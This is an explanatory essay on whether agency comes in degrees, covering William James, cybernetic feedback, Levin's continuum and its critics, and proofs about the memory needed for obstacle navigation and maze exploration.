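# Agency as a matter of degree: detours, delayed gratification, memory and planning in living and artificial systems

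## What it means for agency to come in degrees

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of a goal. People have it and stones do not, but many cases in between are harder to classify, such as bacteria that swim towards food, thermostats, homing torpedoes, worms that regrow lost heads, and programs that play games. One can ask how much agency each of these has instead of ruling it in or out. Answering that requires an account of what makes something more or less of an agent, and much of the literature looks for one in how systems deal with obstacles. Some systems reach a goal only if nothing stands in the way, while others can find a way round.

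In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings fly straight to the magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for as long as the magnet stays there and never slide around the edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing separates them, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds some other way. He changes his path to reach the same end, while the filings reach the magnet only if nothing blocks their one path. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog, each at the bottom of a vessel of water with a jar inverted above. The bubbles lodge under the jar, but the frog explores until it goes back down, finds the rim and gets out, which James described as "the fixed end, the varying means".

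James offered this as a yes-or-no test for the presence of mind. More recent writers have turned it into a scale and a definition of intelligence. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) credits him with the sentence "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", which does not occur in the chapter about Romeo, and equates a system's competency with its ability to reach a target from diverse starting positions. Still, some of James's own material points toward a scale. The physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that they, too, would often go back down and come out under the rim. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with the right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose, since a machine does not adapt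 in this way; the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James declined to settle the matter, and a few pages later he compared the same wiping movements to those of a jumping-jack. A scale of goal-directedness can accommodate the result without deciding whether there is a little mind in the frog's spinal cord or the test picks up something that falls short of mind.

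### Feedback

Fifty years later engineers could build machines that steered themselves towards a target, which fell somewhere between the filings and Romeo. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. They admitted that this was vague, and were more precise about one mechanism, negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next so as to reduce that difference.

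Their example was a target-seeking torpedo. The household thermostat, which Wiener used in *Cybernetics* to show a feedback chain with no human link in it, is simpler. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. When the room is at 17, it opens the damper or sends more fuel to the furnace, and above 20 it cuts the fuel. If a window blows open and the room cools, the furnace runs for longer, although nobody designed the thermostat to detect open windows. But a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of the house swing violently, which Wiener likened to the tremor of a patient with a damaged cerebellum.

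Rosenblueth and his co-authors also outlined a rough ranking of purposeful behavior. A snake's strike is purposeful but runs without feedback, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, and throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone.

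Feedback alone does not enable a system to get around an obstacle. A torpedo that always turns toward its target ship will run into a breakwater in its way, and the error signal will hold it there, much as a magnet holds iron filings against a card placed between them.

### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers usually use two words, persistence and plasticity, to describe what feedback makes possible. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) defines persistence as the tendency to return to a path towards a goal after something pushes the system off it. For example, a torpedo drawn off course by the sounds of passing whales turns back towards the ship once the whales leave. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from different starting points, as when a student gets to the lecture hall from the dining hall or from her dorm.

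The philosopher Ernest Nagel's older definition, which Bedau discusses in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, also counts a system as plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths. This covers two very different abilities. A torpedo can reach its target from the south as easily as from the west, because one steering rule works everywhere in open water. Romeo, by contrast, takes another path because his usual one is blocked.

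Persistence and plasticity do not have to rise together. Lee and McShea imagine a man who always has the goal in mind but works towards it in tiny zigzags, nearly all of them in roughly the right direction. They also imagine a woman who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a burst of perfect progress. On their definitions, he is persistent but not very plastic, and she is the reverse. If that is right, "degree of goal-directedness" may refer to at least two quantities.

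Bedau objects that both properties are too easy to have. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a nudge, and so does a pendulum with some friction, yet nobody thinks either has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system, and Bedau replied with a series of increasingly odd pendulums. One whose bob hangs on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets Nagel's requirement. A steel bob above a magnet would meet a requirement for two independent restoring forces. Requiring coordination between those forces excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that hold the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, a textbook case of goal-directedness. Bedau blames the attempt to describe goals without reference to value.

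If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl can rank lowest on the scale without discrediting it. This only partly solves the problem, because in a smooth bowl the marble does about as well as anything could. Its limits show if someone cuts a second hollow into the side of the bowl, where the marble may stop for good. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) make persistence and plasticity the minimum for any intelligence, at the bottom of a long list of graded capacities. They grant both to a thermostat and deny them to a chunk of granite, but the marble in its bowl is a harder case for their view than the granite.

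### Three agents in a field

*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), an interactive web page, shows why an observer may need to change the surroundings to tell agents apart. Three small programs each steer an agent towards some food. At every step, each program receives the positions of its agent and the food, and returns up, down, left or right. In an open field with the food off to the right, all three agents walk straight to it, and an observer could not tell them apart however long they watched.

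If the food is moved, agent A still goes right, because its whole program is to return "right". B and C both turn and head for the food. If a wall is then drawn in front of the food, B still heads for the food and runs into the wall, while C plans a way around it.

Suppose the food is four squares to the right on a grid, and the wall is three squares tall, two squares along and centred on the straight path. B takes one step and is then three squares from the food, with the wall in front of it. A step up or down would increase the distance to four, so B, which only takes steps towards the food, is stuck. C can go one square right, two up, three right and two down. This route takes eight steps instead of four, and the distance to the food rises from three to five before it falls to zero.

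The agents therefore differed in degree all along, but the difference showed only when the environment changed. An observer who cannot read their code has to make such changes to find the differences, and each change reveals only some of them. Moving the food revealed A's limits but left B and C tied, and a single wall might leave C tied with another agent that would get lost in a maze.

How agents rank may also depend on their environment. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, describes agency as staying on track despite being buffeted. A ball kicked across a car park goes wherever the wind sends it, while a person walking to the car steps round the children in the way. Millgram argues that no single way of staying on track works in every environment. Sticking to plans, for example, works in an orderly society but is futile in a failed state. People who do more of whatever is going well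 can pick up new goals when old ones lapse, but unlike pure planners, they are open to addiction. Lee and McShea likewise hold that the same entity can be more goal-directed in some circumstances than in others. A claim about a system's degree of agency is therefore of little use unless it specifies the environment and disturbances on which it is based.

### What it takes to get round the wall

All three agents have a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation or for each history of what the system has observed. Unlike C's, B's policy is *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the step that most reduces the present distance to the goal. This makes B vulnerable to traps.

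No policy that uses only the two positions can take the agent straight to the food in an open field and also get it round a wall, because the positions contain no information about walls. When the food is to the right, the policy returns "right" and the wall blocks the move. The agent has not moved, so the inputs are unchanged and the policy returns "right" again, forever. To get round the wall, the agent needs either to see it or to have *memory*, some trace of past events (such as the failed move) that can alter what the system does now.

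C also has a *world model* and uses it to plan. A world model is internal information, such as a map of the field, from which a system can predict the results of its actions. *Planning* means using these predictions to choose, by working out where the available routes lead before taking one.

An agent can get around a barrier without planning. With very little memory and no map, it could get around a simple wall by following the rule "after a bump, keep one hand on the wall and walk". James's frog and Romeo both pass James's test, but the frog gets out by restless exploration, whereas Romeo presumably looks at the wall first.

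### Two meanings of delayed gratification

The phrase "delayed gratification" covers two abilities, so it can mislead when someone compares an animal that has one with a cell or a program that has the other. In work on children and animals, it usually means turning down a small reward now to get a better one later. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* gave children and AI agents the same tasks in a simulated arena. In one task, a green "fruit" and then two yellow ones fall off a ramp, and a player gets the most points by waiting for the yellow ones and taking them before the green.

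Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, use "delayed gratification" to mean going temporarily further from a goal in order to gain later. In the sorting algorithms they study, a row of numbers may become less orderly for a while before it is sorted. This differs from delayed gratification in the sense of turning down a reward, which doesn't happen in these algorithms. Levin and Resnik put both meanings into a single entry on their list.

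Waiting requires *inhibitory control*, which means holding back a strong immediate response that would defeat the goal, and some way of favouring the later reward, but it doesn't require a route. Reaching a goal by first moving away from it requires a route or luck, and may involve only one reward. Performance on the two can also differ. In the Animal-AI comparison, an agent called "ironbar" succeeded at waiting for the fruit, where the average child did poorly, but did worse than the average child on a detour round a transparent barrier. With only one task of each kind, this is weak evidence, but it is enough reason not to infer one ability from the other. It is clearer to keep "delay of gratification" for waiting and to call the temporary retreat *backtracking*.

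Whether a move counts as backtracking depends on how one measures distance. C moves away from the food before reaching it if one counts squares as if the wall were not there, but every move shortens the remaining distance along the shortest open route, from eight steps to seven, then six. A retreat on the observer's measure therefore need not be a sacrifice for the system. Random movement can also produce backtracking, as when a drunkard staggers backwards before going through a door, so a claim of skill needs a *null model*, a standard of goal-free (usually random) behaviour that the system has to beat.

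### Performance and mechanism

One can rate a system by what it achieves under a range of disturbances, or look inside to see how it does so. Rosenblueth and colleagues made this distinction in 1943. "Behavioristic" study relates an object's output to its input and leaves out its internal organisation, which "functional" study examines. The distinction is not easy to maintain. Lee and McShea place Rosenblueth and colleagues in the mechanistic tradition because of feedback, although the group called its own method behaviouristic. The same distinction appears in AI safety research. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from work at the research institute MIRI, contrasts predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals with finding out how the system represents and uses a goal.

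Suppose a fourth agent, D, has a table that lists the right move for every square and every wall the experimenter has thought of. D has no map and predicts nothing, but it matches C step for step in the experimenter's tests. Does equal performance imply an equal degree of agency? This question arises with every kind of evidence, whether the subject is a crow, a slime mould or a language model.

Someone who cares only about behaviour will say yes, provided that the match holds under every possible disturbance, not just those already tested. Someone who thinks agency lies in how a system uses its goal will disagree. The two views differ less in practice, because nobody can test every disturbance. If an obstacle appears that the table leaves out, D fails, while C can work out a new route. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps predict how a system will perform in tests that nobody has run. People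 still dispute whether the mechanism matters beyond that.

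## Arguments for and against a continuum from cells to people

The biologist Michael Levin has proposed the most ambitious scale of agency. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) puts cells, tissues, animals, people and machines on one continuum and denies that any line separates "just physics" from true cognition. He defines intelligence as skill at moving through a space towards its desirable regions without getting stuck in a local minimum, a spot that is better than everywhere next to it but worse than somewhere further off, like the second hollow in the marble's bowl. The space need not be physical. An embryo moves through a space of possible body shapes, and a cell through a space of possible patterns of gene activity. Each is a *problem space*, which consists of a set of states, the moves between them and the states that count as success.

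Levin and Resnik restated the framework in February 2026 with a list of 26 characteristics. They hold that an agent's intelligence corresponds roughly to which of these it has. An agent needs at least persistence and plasticity, which even a thermostat has. The other characteristics include learning, novelty (a bird trapped in an airport builds its nest on a steel beam), planning (an animal gathers materials to make a feeding tool), delayed gratification, language and morality.

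The order of the list can't be read as a ranking. Consciousness comes eleventh, five places ahead of planning, although Levin and Resnik associate it with the highest forms of intelligence. Memory has no entry of its own but appears under information processing, learning and problem-solving. The list therefore places planning and delayed gratification above the bare minimum, but doesn't show which of the two is higher or whether either ranks above learning. Watson (2023) gives delayed gratification much more weight, describing a system as goal-directed in the sense that it gives up short-term gains for long-term ones.

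People also disagree about where the scale should start. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, grants that thermostats and guided missiles are purposive but denies that they are agents, because their goals come from whoever designed them. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask whether a living thing, or part of one, would keep itself going and perhaps reproduce if it were placed at random in its normal surroundings. Many cells would, as would most organisms and whole honeybee colonies. A gene would not, and most tissues and organs would die unless a surgeon reconnected them correctly. This is a difficulty for Levin, much of whose evidence concerns tissues that rebuild lost parts. He could answer that a tissue may pursue a shape while depending on a blood supply, as a diver depends on an air hose. Bourrat and Barron offer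 the test only as a crude guide to which living systems are candidates for having goals.

### The size of a goal and the ways of changing it

In physics, an event's light cone is the region of space and time that the event could affect or be affected by. Levin applied the term to goals. An agent's *cognitive light cone* is the region of space and time in which conditions can prompt the agent to take corrective action. A thermostat's cone covers one room at the present moment. The cone of a woman saving for her grandchildren's education extends decades ahead and may include people who do not exist yet.

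The light cone measures how large a system's goals are, not how well the system pursues them, so ranking systems by cone size and by competence can give opposite orders. A missile that steers greedily at a target a thousand kilometres away has a larger cone than the planning agent C, whose food is four squares away, but C handles obstacles better. Levin and Resnik in effect accept this distinction, since they treat a self as a combination of a space of options, a light cone, and processes for navigating that space with some competence.

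Levin's other measure is the *spectrum of persuadability*, which ranks a system by the best way of changing what it does. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires understanding its works and rebuilding them. With a thermostat, one only needs to know how to reset the target temperature, which the thermostat then maintains. One can train a dog with rewards and punishments without knowing how its brain turns them into new habits. With a person, a good argument may be enough. To place a system on the spectrum, Levin would compare how much prediction and control each approach gives with the knowledge and effort it requires. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat doesn't help to predict or control it, and managing a dog as if it were clockwork would take an impossible amount of micromanagement.

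One of Levin and Resnik's examples from tissues is a 24-hour stimulus that set off a year and a half of regrowth in a vertebrate's leg, with nobody directing the individual cells. But a small input with a large, orderly result is weak evidence of agency by itself. Pressing one button on a washing machine starts an hour of filling, heating, rinsing and spinning, and the person who presses it need not know how the machine works. To distinguish the two cases, one would have to see what each system does when something goes wrong halfway through. Levin and Resnik agree that observation alone cannot reveal such competencies, and they call for experiments that disturb the system.

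### Control from the inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also think that agency comes in degrees, but they separate it from goal-directedness, and their scale can run the opposite way from Levin's. They hold that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger structure around it, which they call a field. A dung beetle carrying dung heads straight away from the pile, over stones and through grass, so that other beetles cannot rob it. It steers by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile, although they still had the internal machinery for walking and steering. By the same reasoning, a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, if only minimally, because gravity guides it to the bottom.

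Babcock and McShea define agency as control of the self by the self. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out whatever she does. The other swims out to escape noisy children, and her own wants direct her muscles. Both are goal-directed, but only the second moves out as an agent. Agency increases with the number of layers of control nested inside a system, and with the number of such hierarchies running side by side. A rock has next to none, a bacterium some, a beetle more and a human a great deal. Even a hurricane has a little, because its overall rotation shapes the eye within it.

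On Babcock and McShea's account, a bacterium has more agency when it is far from food. In a food gradient, the concentration of food partly steers it. Outside one, its own machinery determines where it goes, and it eventually starves. A beetle that steers by the sky likewise gains agency when it can't see the sky and loses its way. Babcock and McShea accept this result and conclude that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, giving some up in exchange for guidance.

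Their quantity is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will get around a wall. More steering from within may even make things worse, since, as they point out, a beetle that relied on a map wired into its brain would go astray whenever the map didn't match the ground. The layers are also hard to count in practice. They call the link between nesting and agency a heuristic, and admit that deep nesting makes a high degree of agency likely without guaranteeing it. Still, their quantity captures something that competence at reaching goals leaves out. A leaf on a stream and a swimmer may arrive at the same spot, but only the swimmer did any steering, and that difference matters to most people's idea of agency.

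### One scale or several abilities

Other writers prefer distinct stages to a continuum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described four kinds of creature: those with behaviour fixed by evolution, those that learn by trial and error, those that test actions in an inner model before risking them, and those that think with tools from their culture, such as words. The psychologist Michael Tomasello also has four stages: goal-directed, intentional, rational and socially normative agents. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, name five levels, starting with the basic life processes. They hold that there is no life without agency, so their scale starts with living things and has no obvious place for a thermostat.

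Agency could vary continuously, rise in distinct steps or consist of separate abilities. Each possibility would produce a different pattern of results if many systems were tested on many tasks. If agency rises in steps, no system should have a higher capacity without the lower ones. Any system that can plan should also be able to learn, and any system that can learn should also be able to correct its course. If agency varies continuously, the order should be the same, but there should be systems at every point between, say, learning and planning. If the abilities are separate, the ranking of systems should change from task to task, so that one animal does better than another at waiting for a reward but worse at detours.

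Levin and Resnik's list illustrates how far apart these possibilities are. Suppose each of the 24 characteristics other than persistence and plasticity is either present or absent. A strict ladder allows only 25 profiles, from none of the 24 to all of them. If the characteristics can occur in any combination, there are 2 to the power of 24, or nearly 17 million. The actual number must be somewhere in between, because some characteristics need others; planning, for instance, needs some representation of what actions lead to. But if there are many more than 25 profiles, systems often won't fit into a single order. A system can rank above another if it has all the same characteristics and at least one more. If each has a characteristic the other lacks, ranking them requires deciding how much each characteristic is worth, which experiments will not settle.

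The limited evidence leans towards separate abilities. The Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* describes how researchers reviewed 40 years of comparative psychology and rejected the assumption that cognitive skills cluster in animals as they do in humans. The AI agent that did better than the average child at waiting for fruit, but worse at a detour, also suggests separate abilities, though two tasks are weak evidence. A failure at a detour may come from poor eyesight or an unfamiliar apparatus, so showing that the abilities are separate would take several tests of each, with the same pattern in most of them. Levin himself denies that his continuum is a linear ladder of nature. He and Resnik call goal-directedness a family-resemblance concept, a cluster of overlapping traits with no fixed set that every case must have. This view is sensible, but it does not allow every system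 to be ranked above or below every other.

### Whether the words keep their meaning

The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that when biologists write that plants or bacteria learn, decide or choose, they must mean something different from what people mean when they say that Anna chooses water instead of beer. *Are plants cognitive?*, in which Segundo-Ortin and Calvo respond to Adams, reports his comparison between plants and a garage door. The door stops when a sensor detects an object in the way, and some plants fold their leaves when they detect a drop in temperature. Information controls both responses, but in his view neither the door nor the plant thinks. Adams accepts such words as metaphors and objects only when someone means them literally. Levin means them literally. He wants to drop the quotation marks around mental terms because he sees only a difference of degree between knowing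 and "knowing".

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants are much more flexible than garage doors. In one experiment, roots growing down towards a salty layer bent upwards before they touched it. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for some days without the sun to track. Adams knew about the leaves, and answered that whether this is anticipation in the cognitive sense depends on the mechanism, in particular on whether the plant represents the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think he conflates what the plant does with what explains it. They also concede that a simple rule might account for some of the behaviour, for example if a high dose of salt merely overrides the root's response to gravity.

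Levin's appeal to experimental usefulness does not answer this objection, because Adams can agree that cognitive language is useful, as metaphors often are, without accepting that plants are cognitive. Colaço (2022) makes this distinction in the title *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*. Evidence about mechanism would count against Adams, such as an internal state that represents where the sun will be and redirects the leaves when an experimenter alters it. A daily clock that turned the leaves on schedule would not obviously qualify. But Adams's objection does little to undermine a scale of goal-directedness, because one can define and measure persistence, backtracking or success at getting round a wall without using the word "cognition".

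### Likeness without common descent

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) proposes comparing cognitive abilities across species by ancestry, as biologists do with other traits. This often gives a different answer from comparing appearances. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk, for example, count as the same trait despite their different uses. By this rule, if a crow and a slime mould both get round a barrier, the similarity would not be reliable evidence that they share an ability, because sharing an ability depends on what they inherited from common ancestors.

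Levin can reply that he is asking a different question, which must also cover machines. A robot has no biological ancestors, but one can still ask whether a robot or a rat gets out of a maze more reliably. Figdor seems to allow for such questions. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) describes human, cybernetic and phylogenetic (ancestry-based) schemes for thinking about cognition, argues that each can ground valid research, and leaves open how they fit together. Comparisons of function are therefore legitimate, as long as nobody infers a shared history or mechanism from them.

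Levin and Resnik sometimes argue from ancestry. To explain why we should expect cognition in things without brains, they point out that ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters are ancient and already do brain-like signalling in films of bacteria. Figdor's standards apply to this argument, and one of her examples counts against it. Mammals and flies share the gene Pax-6, which plays a key role in the development of their eyes, but the eyes themselves do not descend from a common eye. Bacteria and brains could likewise share channels and transmitters without sharing any ability that depends on them. Only a comparison of lineages can show whether such an ability was inherited from a common ancestor, however many good experiments Levin's framework inspires.

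### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, would drop the concept of agency from most of biology. They reject the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation. A bacterium, for example, heads for food because bacteria that did so left more descendants, and feedback mechanisms explain how it does this. The other is pursuing a goal represented in the mind, which people can do, and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems. In their view, this leaves nothing for a general notion of agency to explain. Saying that the body has the goal of healing a wound, for instance, does not help anyone predict when healing will fail, and no experimenter can remove the body's "agency" while leaving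 everything else alone to see how the wound is affected.

Like Bedau, they think that persistence and plasticity are too easy to have. Their example is death, which organisms reach from all sorts of starting points and despite all sorts of interference, though nobody takes it to be their goal. Answering this objection requires a further property, feedback. A thermostat runs the furnace for longer when a draught cools the room, but when a doctor saves a patient's life, the patient's body does not work harder at dying. Levin and Resnik mention a feedback loop but require it only in what they call a significant agent, and they would do better to require it in every agent.

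DiFrisco and Gawne are also sharply critical of gradualism. They argue that although birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, it explains nothing to say that those dinosaurs could already fly to a lesser degree. They see no more reason to say that bacteria already have a little of what people have. The science writer Philip Ball answers that there are good definitions of agency that do not involve conscious deliberation. The comparison with flight works better for some capacities than for others. A thermostat, a bacterium and a person can all return to some target after a disturbance, and one can measure how long each takes, so a scale of persistence covers all three. Planning may be more like flight, absent in most systems and present in a few.

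Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, mainly argues that agency is a phenomenon to be explained, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and so does not compete with mechanisms or natural selection. Natural selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not which way a particular hare will turn. This justifies keeping the word "agency", but if mechanisms explain agency, then most of the explanation comes from studying those mechanisms, which is roughly what DiFrisco and Gawne wanted.

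Levin and Resnik make the bolder claim that thinking in terms of goals leads to discoveries. They say that treating cells as problem-solvers led researchers to several findings about how bodies take shape, when knowing the genes and proteins had not been enough. They expect more from cases such as flatworms that regrow barium-tolerant heads. If they are right, this answers the objection that the idea yields no testable research, but their claim is hard to check after the fact. They complain that once someone has found an effect, others can always explain it in chemical terms, but it is just as easy to credit the discovery to the discoverer's philosophy. A fairer test would give two teams the same problem, such as getting a tissue to regrow. One team would look for a target state to rewrite and the other for the pathways involved, and a referee would compare how much each had to know and do.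 Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay sympathetic to the idea of agency, concedes that there is not yet a proper theory of agency with a research programme.

Success in such a trial would show that treating tissues as if they had goals is useful. Bourrat and Barron accept that explanations in terms of goals are shorter and can suggest hypotheses, but warn that they may leave out critical details and mislead researchers. They also find Levin unclear about whether he means real goals or as-if goals. Levin and Resnik hardly separate the two, because they hold that a goal exists wherever goal-based tools give an observer good prediction and control. Someone who rejects that definition can accept all their experimental results and still deny that cells have goals.

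## Proofs about how much memory and modelling a navigator needs

Mathematicians and roboticists have proved several results about what a system must contain to get around an obstacle. These results apply to any system that meets their assumptions, living or not, and don't depend on whether cells have goals.

In this example, an agent starts at (0,0) on a square grid, with food at (6,0) and a cup-shaped wall between them. The back of the cup runs along x = 4 from y = −2 to y = 2, and an arm extends west from each end to x = 2. In the plan below, S is the start, F is the food and # is a wall.

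```
 y
 3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 2   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  #  .  .
 0   S  .  .  X  #  .  F
-1   .  .  .  .  #  .  .
-2   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
-3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
     0  1  2  3  4  5  6   x
```

B, the greedy agent from the open field, takes three steps east and gets stuck at X. X is three steps from the food, ignoring the wall, and every open square next to it is four steps away. The shortest way out takes 13 steps: two west, three north, five east and three south. Along it, the distance to the food rises from three to eight at (1,3) before it falls. Every route has to make this climb, because it must pass through (1,3) or (1,−3) or go even farther around.

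Suppose B takes a random step one time in five, with all four directions equally likely, and is otherwise greedy (going east if a step north or south would help equally). To get straight out of the cup, it needs five wrong steps in a row. Each particular wrong step has a chance of 1 in 20, and six sequences of five lead out. The chance that B's next five steps free it is therefore 6/20⁵, or about 1 in 530,000. Less direct escapes raise the chance of getting out somewhat. Arms one square longer would cut the chance of a direct escape by a factor of 15. If half of B's steps are random, that chance rises to about 1 in 5,500, but B also strays more often in the open field.

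A wall-follower needs to store only a few numbers. It walks along the line y = 0 until it hits the wall at X, records that it is three steps from the food, then turns left and follows the wall, keeping the wall on its right. It leaves the wall when it meets the line again at a point closer to the food than where it hit the wall. This route takes it out of the cup, round the upper arm and down the far side to (5,0), one step from the food. It reaches the food 13 steps after hitting the wall, the fewest possible, and 16 steps after starting.

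C, the planner, has a map. It labels the food 0, the open squares next to it 1, their open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the start, which gets 12. It then moves to a square with a lower label at each step and reaches the food in 12 steps. By this measure, B's second and third steps increased its distance from the food from 11 to 13. A greedy rule that used these labels would reach the food.

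### Steering by forces and following walls

Real vehicles can get stuck just as B does. In *potential-field steering*, the target attracts the vehicle, obstacles repel it, and the vehicle moves in the direction of the combined force, like a ball rolling downhill. This takes little computation and works well among scattered obstacles. Inside a cup, though, the pull of the target and the push of the back wall can cancel at some point, while the arms push the vehicle back if it drifts sideways. The vehicle then settles at that point, which is a local minimum. Braitenberg's vehicles, whose sensors drive their wheels directly, can get stuck in a similar way.

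Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little a robot must know to be sure of getting through. Their robot is a point on a plane. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, detects an obstacle only by touching it, and can store a few numbers. They gave two main procedures, now known as *bug algorithms*. Bug1 works as follows:

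1. Move straight towards the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
2. Follow the obstacle's boundary all the way round to the point where you hit it, noting the boundary point nearest to the target.
3. Return to that nearest point by the shorter way and go back to step 1. If the straight line to the target runs into the same obstacle there, stop, because the target is out of reach.

Bug1 stores the nearest point so far, the length of boundary covered since the hit, and the length covered since the nearest point. The two lengths tell it which way back is shorter. Bug2 is less thorough:

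1. Move along the straight line from the start to the target until you reach the target or hit an obstacle.
2. Turn left and follow the boundary until you meet that line again at a point nearer to the target than the hit, with the way ahead clear. Then go back to step 1. If you return to the hit point without finding such a place, stop, because the target is out of reach.

Bug2 needs to store only the line and the hit point. The wall-follower in the cup used Bug2. Bug1 would have needed 40 steps: three to reach the wall, 24 to go round it, 12 to return to (5,0) and one to reach the food.

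Both procedures must end, because the robot is always nearer to the target when it leaves an obstacle than when it hit that obstacle. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved limits on path length. Let D be the straight distance from start to target and p the perimeter of each obstacle that could matter. Bug1 never travels further than D plus 1.5 times the sum of the perimeters. For Bug2, the limit is D plus the sum of np/2, where n is the number of times the line crosses that obstacle. Counted in steps, the cup has D = 6, p = 24 and n = 2, which gives limits of 42 for Bug1 and 30 for Bug2. Bug2 does worse on winding obstacles. If the line crosses an obstacle ten times, the limit includes five trips round it.

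No algorithm for a robot that finds obstacles only by touch can guarantee a much better result. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that for any such algorithm there is a scene in which the path is at least D plus the sum of the obstacles' perimeters, minus an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof also uses a cup. They put the start at the closed end of a long corridor that opens away from the target, let the algorithm run, and then erase every stretch of wall that the robot never touched. The robot would have taken the same path without those stretches. Each remaining stretch has two sides, so a length L of wall has a perimeter of 2L. The robot must travel about L to get out and about L again to come back along the outside, so its detour is about as long as the total perimeter.

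### Mazes that defeat any fixed memory

Bug robots get a lot of help from their sensors. LaValle (2020), in *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments*, points out that sensing the distance and direction of the goal amounts to knowing one's own coordinates. A robot searching a maze for something it can recognise only on arrival has no such help and must avoid going round in circles.

A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and chooses its next move based on its present state and what it senses. Claude Shannon designed one that could explore any maze on a five-by-five grid. *Graph Exploration* (2024) recounts that more than twenty years later, Budach proved that no finite automaton can explore every maze, even with a compass. Roughly, an automaton in monotonous surroundings must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it repeats its behaviour, so someone who knows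 its program can design a maze in which the repetition never leads anywhere new.

Blum and Kozen showed that adding a counter to a finite automaton is enough to escape this limit. LaValle (2020) explains their method in *Algorithms for maze searching*. The robot tracks its latitude, which is how many squares north of its start it is. It also works out whether it has just walked a loop clockwise or anticlockwise by counting right turns minus left turns. A simple loop gives 4 or −4, and these leave different remainders when divided by three, so the robot never has to count turns beyond two. It can then find the westernmost of each obstacle's southernmost corners and act as if a thin wall ran south from there. These imaginary walls join all the obstacles to the outer boundary, so the robot can go round everything in one closed tour by following walls, and it zigzags to cover the squares in between.

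In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, storing the latitude takes 11 bits, while a map with one bit per square takes a million. The robot can search the whole maze and have no map at the end. According to *Graph Exploration by Automata* (Ilcinkas, 2004), two pebbles that the robot can drop, recognise and pick up again can replace the counter. Their positions in effect store numbers too large for the robot's own memory.

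A general graph, a network of junctions joined by passages, is harder to explore than a grid. The robot has no compass and sees only the numbers on the exits, and all junctions with the same number of exits look alike. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2004) proved in *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton* that for any robot with K states there is a network of at most K + 1 junctions that it cannot fully explore. A robot with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so there is a network of at most 1,025 junctions that it cannot fully explore. If no two junctions are more than D passages apart and none has more than d exits, the memory needed in the worst case grows in proportion to D log d. That much memory is enough for a search that follows passages to a set depth and then backs up, remembering the exits it took.

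Pebbles help here as well, but no fixed number is enough for every network. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, found that the number needed grows in proportion to log log n, where n is the number of junctions. This growth is extremely slow, since squaring n adds only one to log log n in base two.

A robot with no memory can explore by choosing exits at random. It will very probably visit every junction within a number of steps proportional to d²n³ log n, according to *Graph Exploration*. With one-way passages, it may need exponentially many steps. Memory can also be stored outside the robot, as when a slime mould in a U-shaped trap avoids its own trail. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) describes how an agent with no memory of its own can explore if each junction can store enough bits to identify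 one of its exits. The number of bits inside an agent is therefore a poor measure of its ability to navigate unless one also knows what it can sense, what it can mark and whether it can choose at random.

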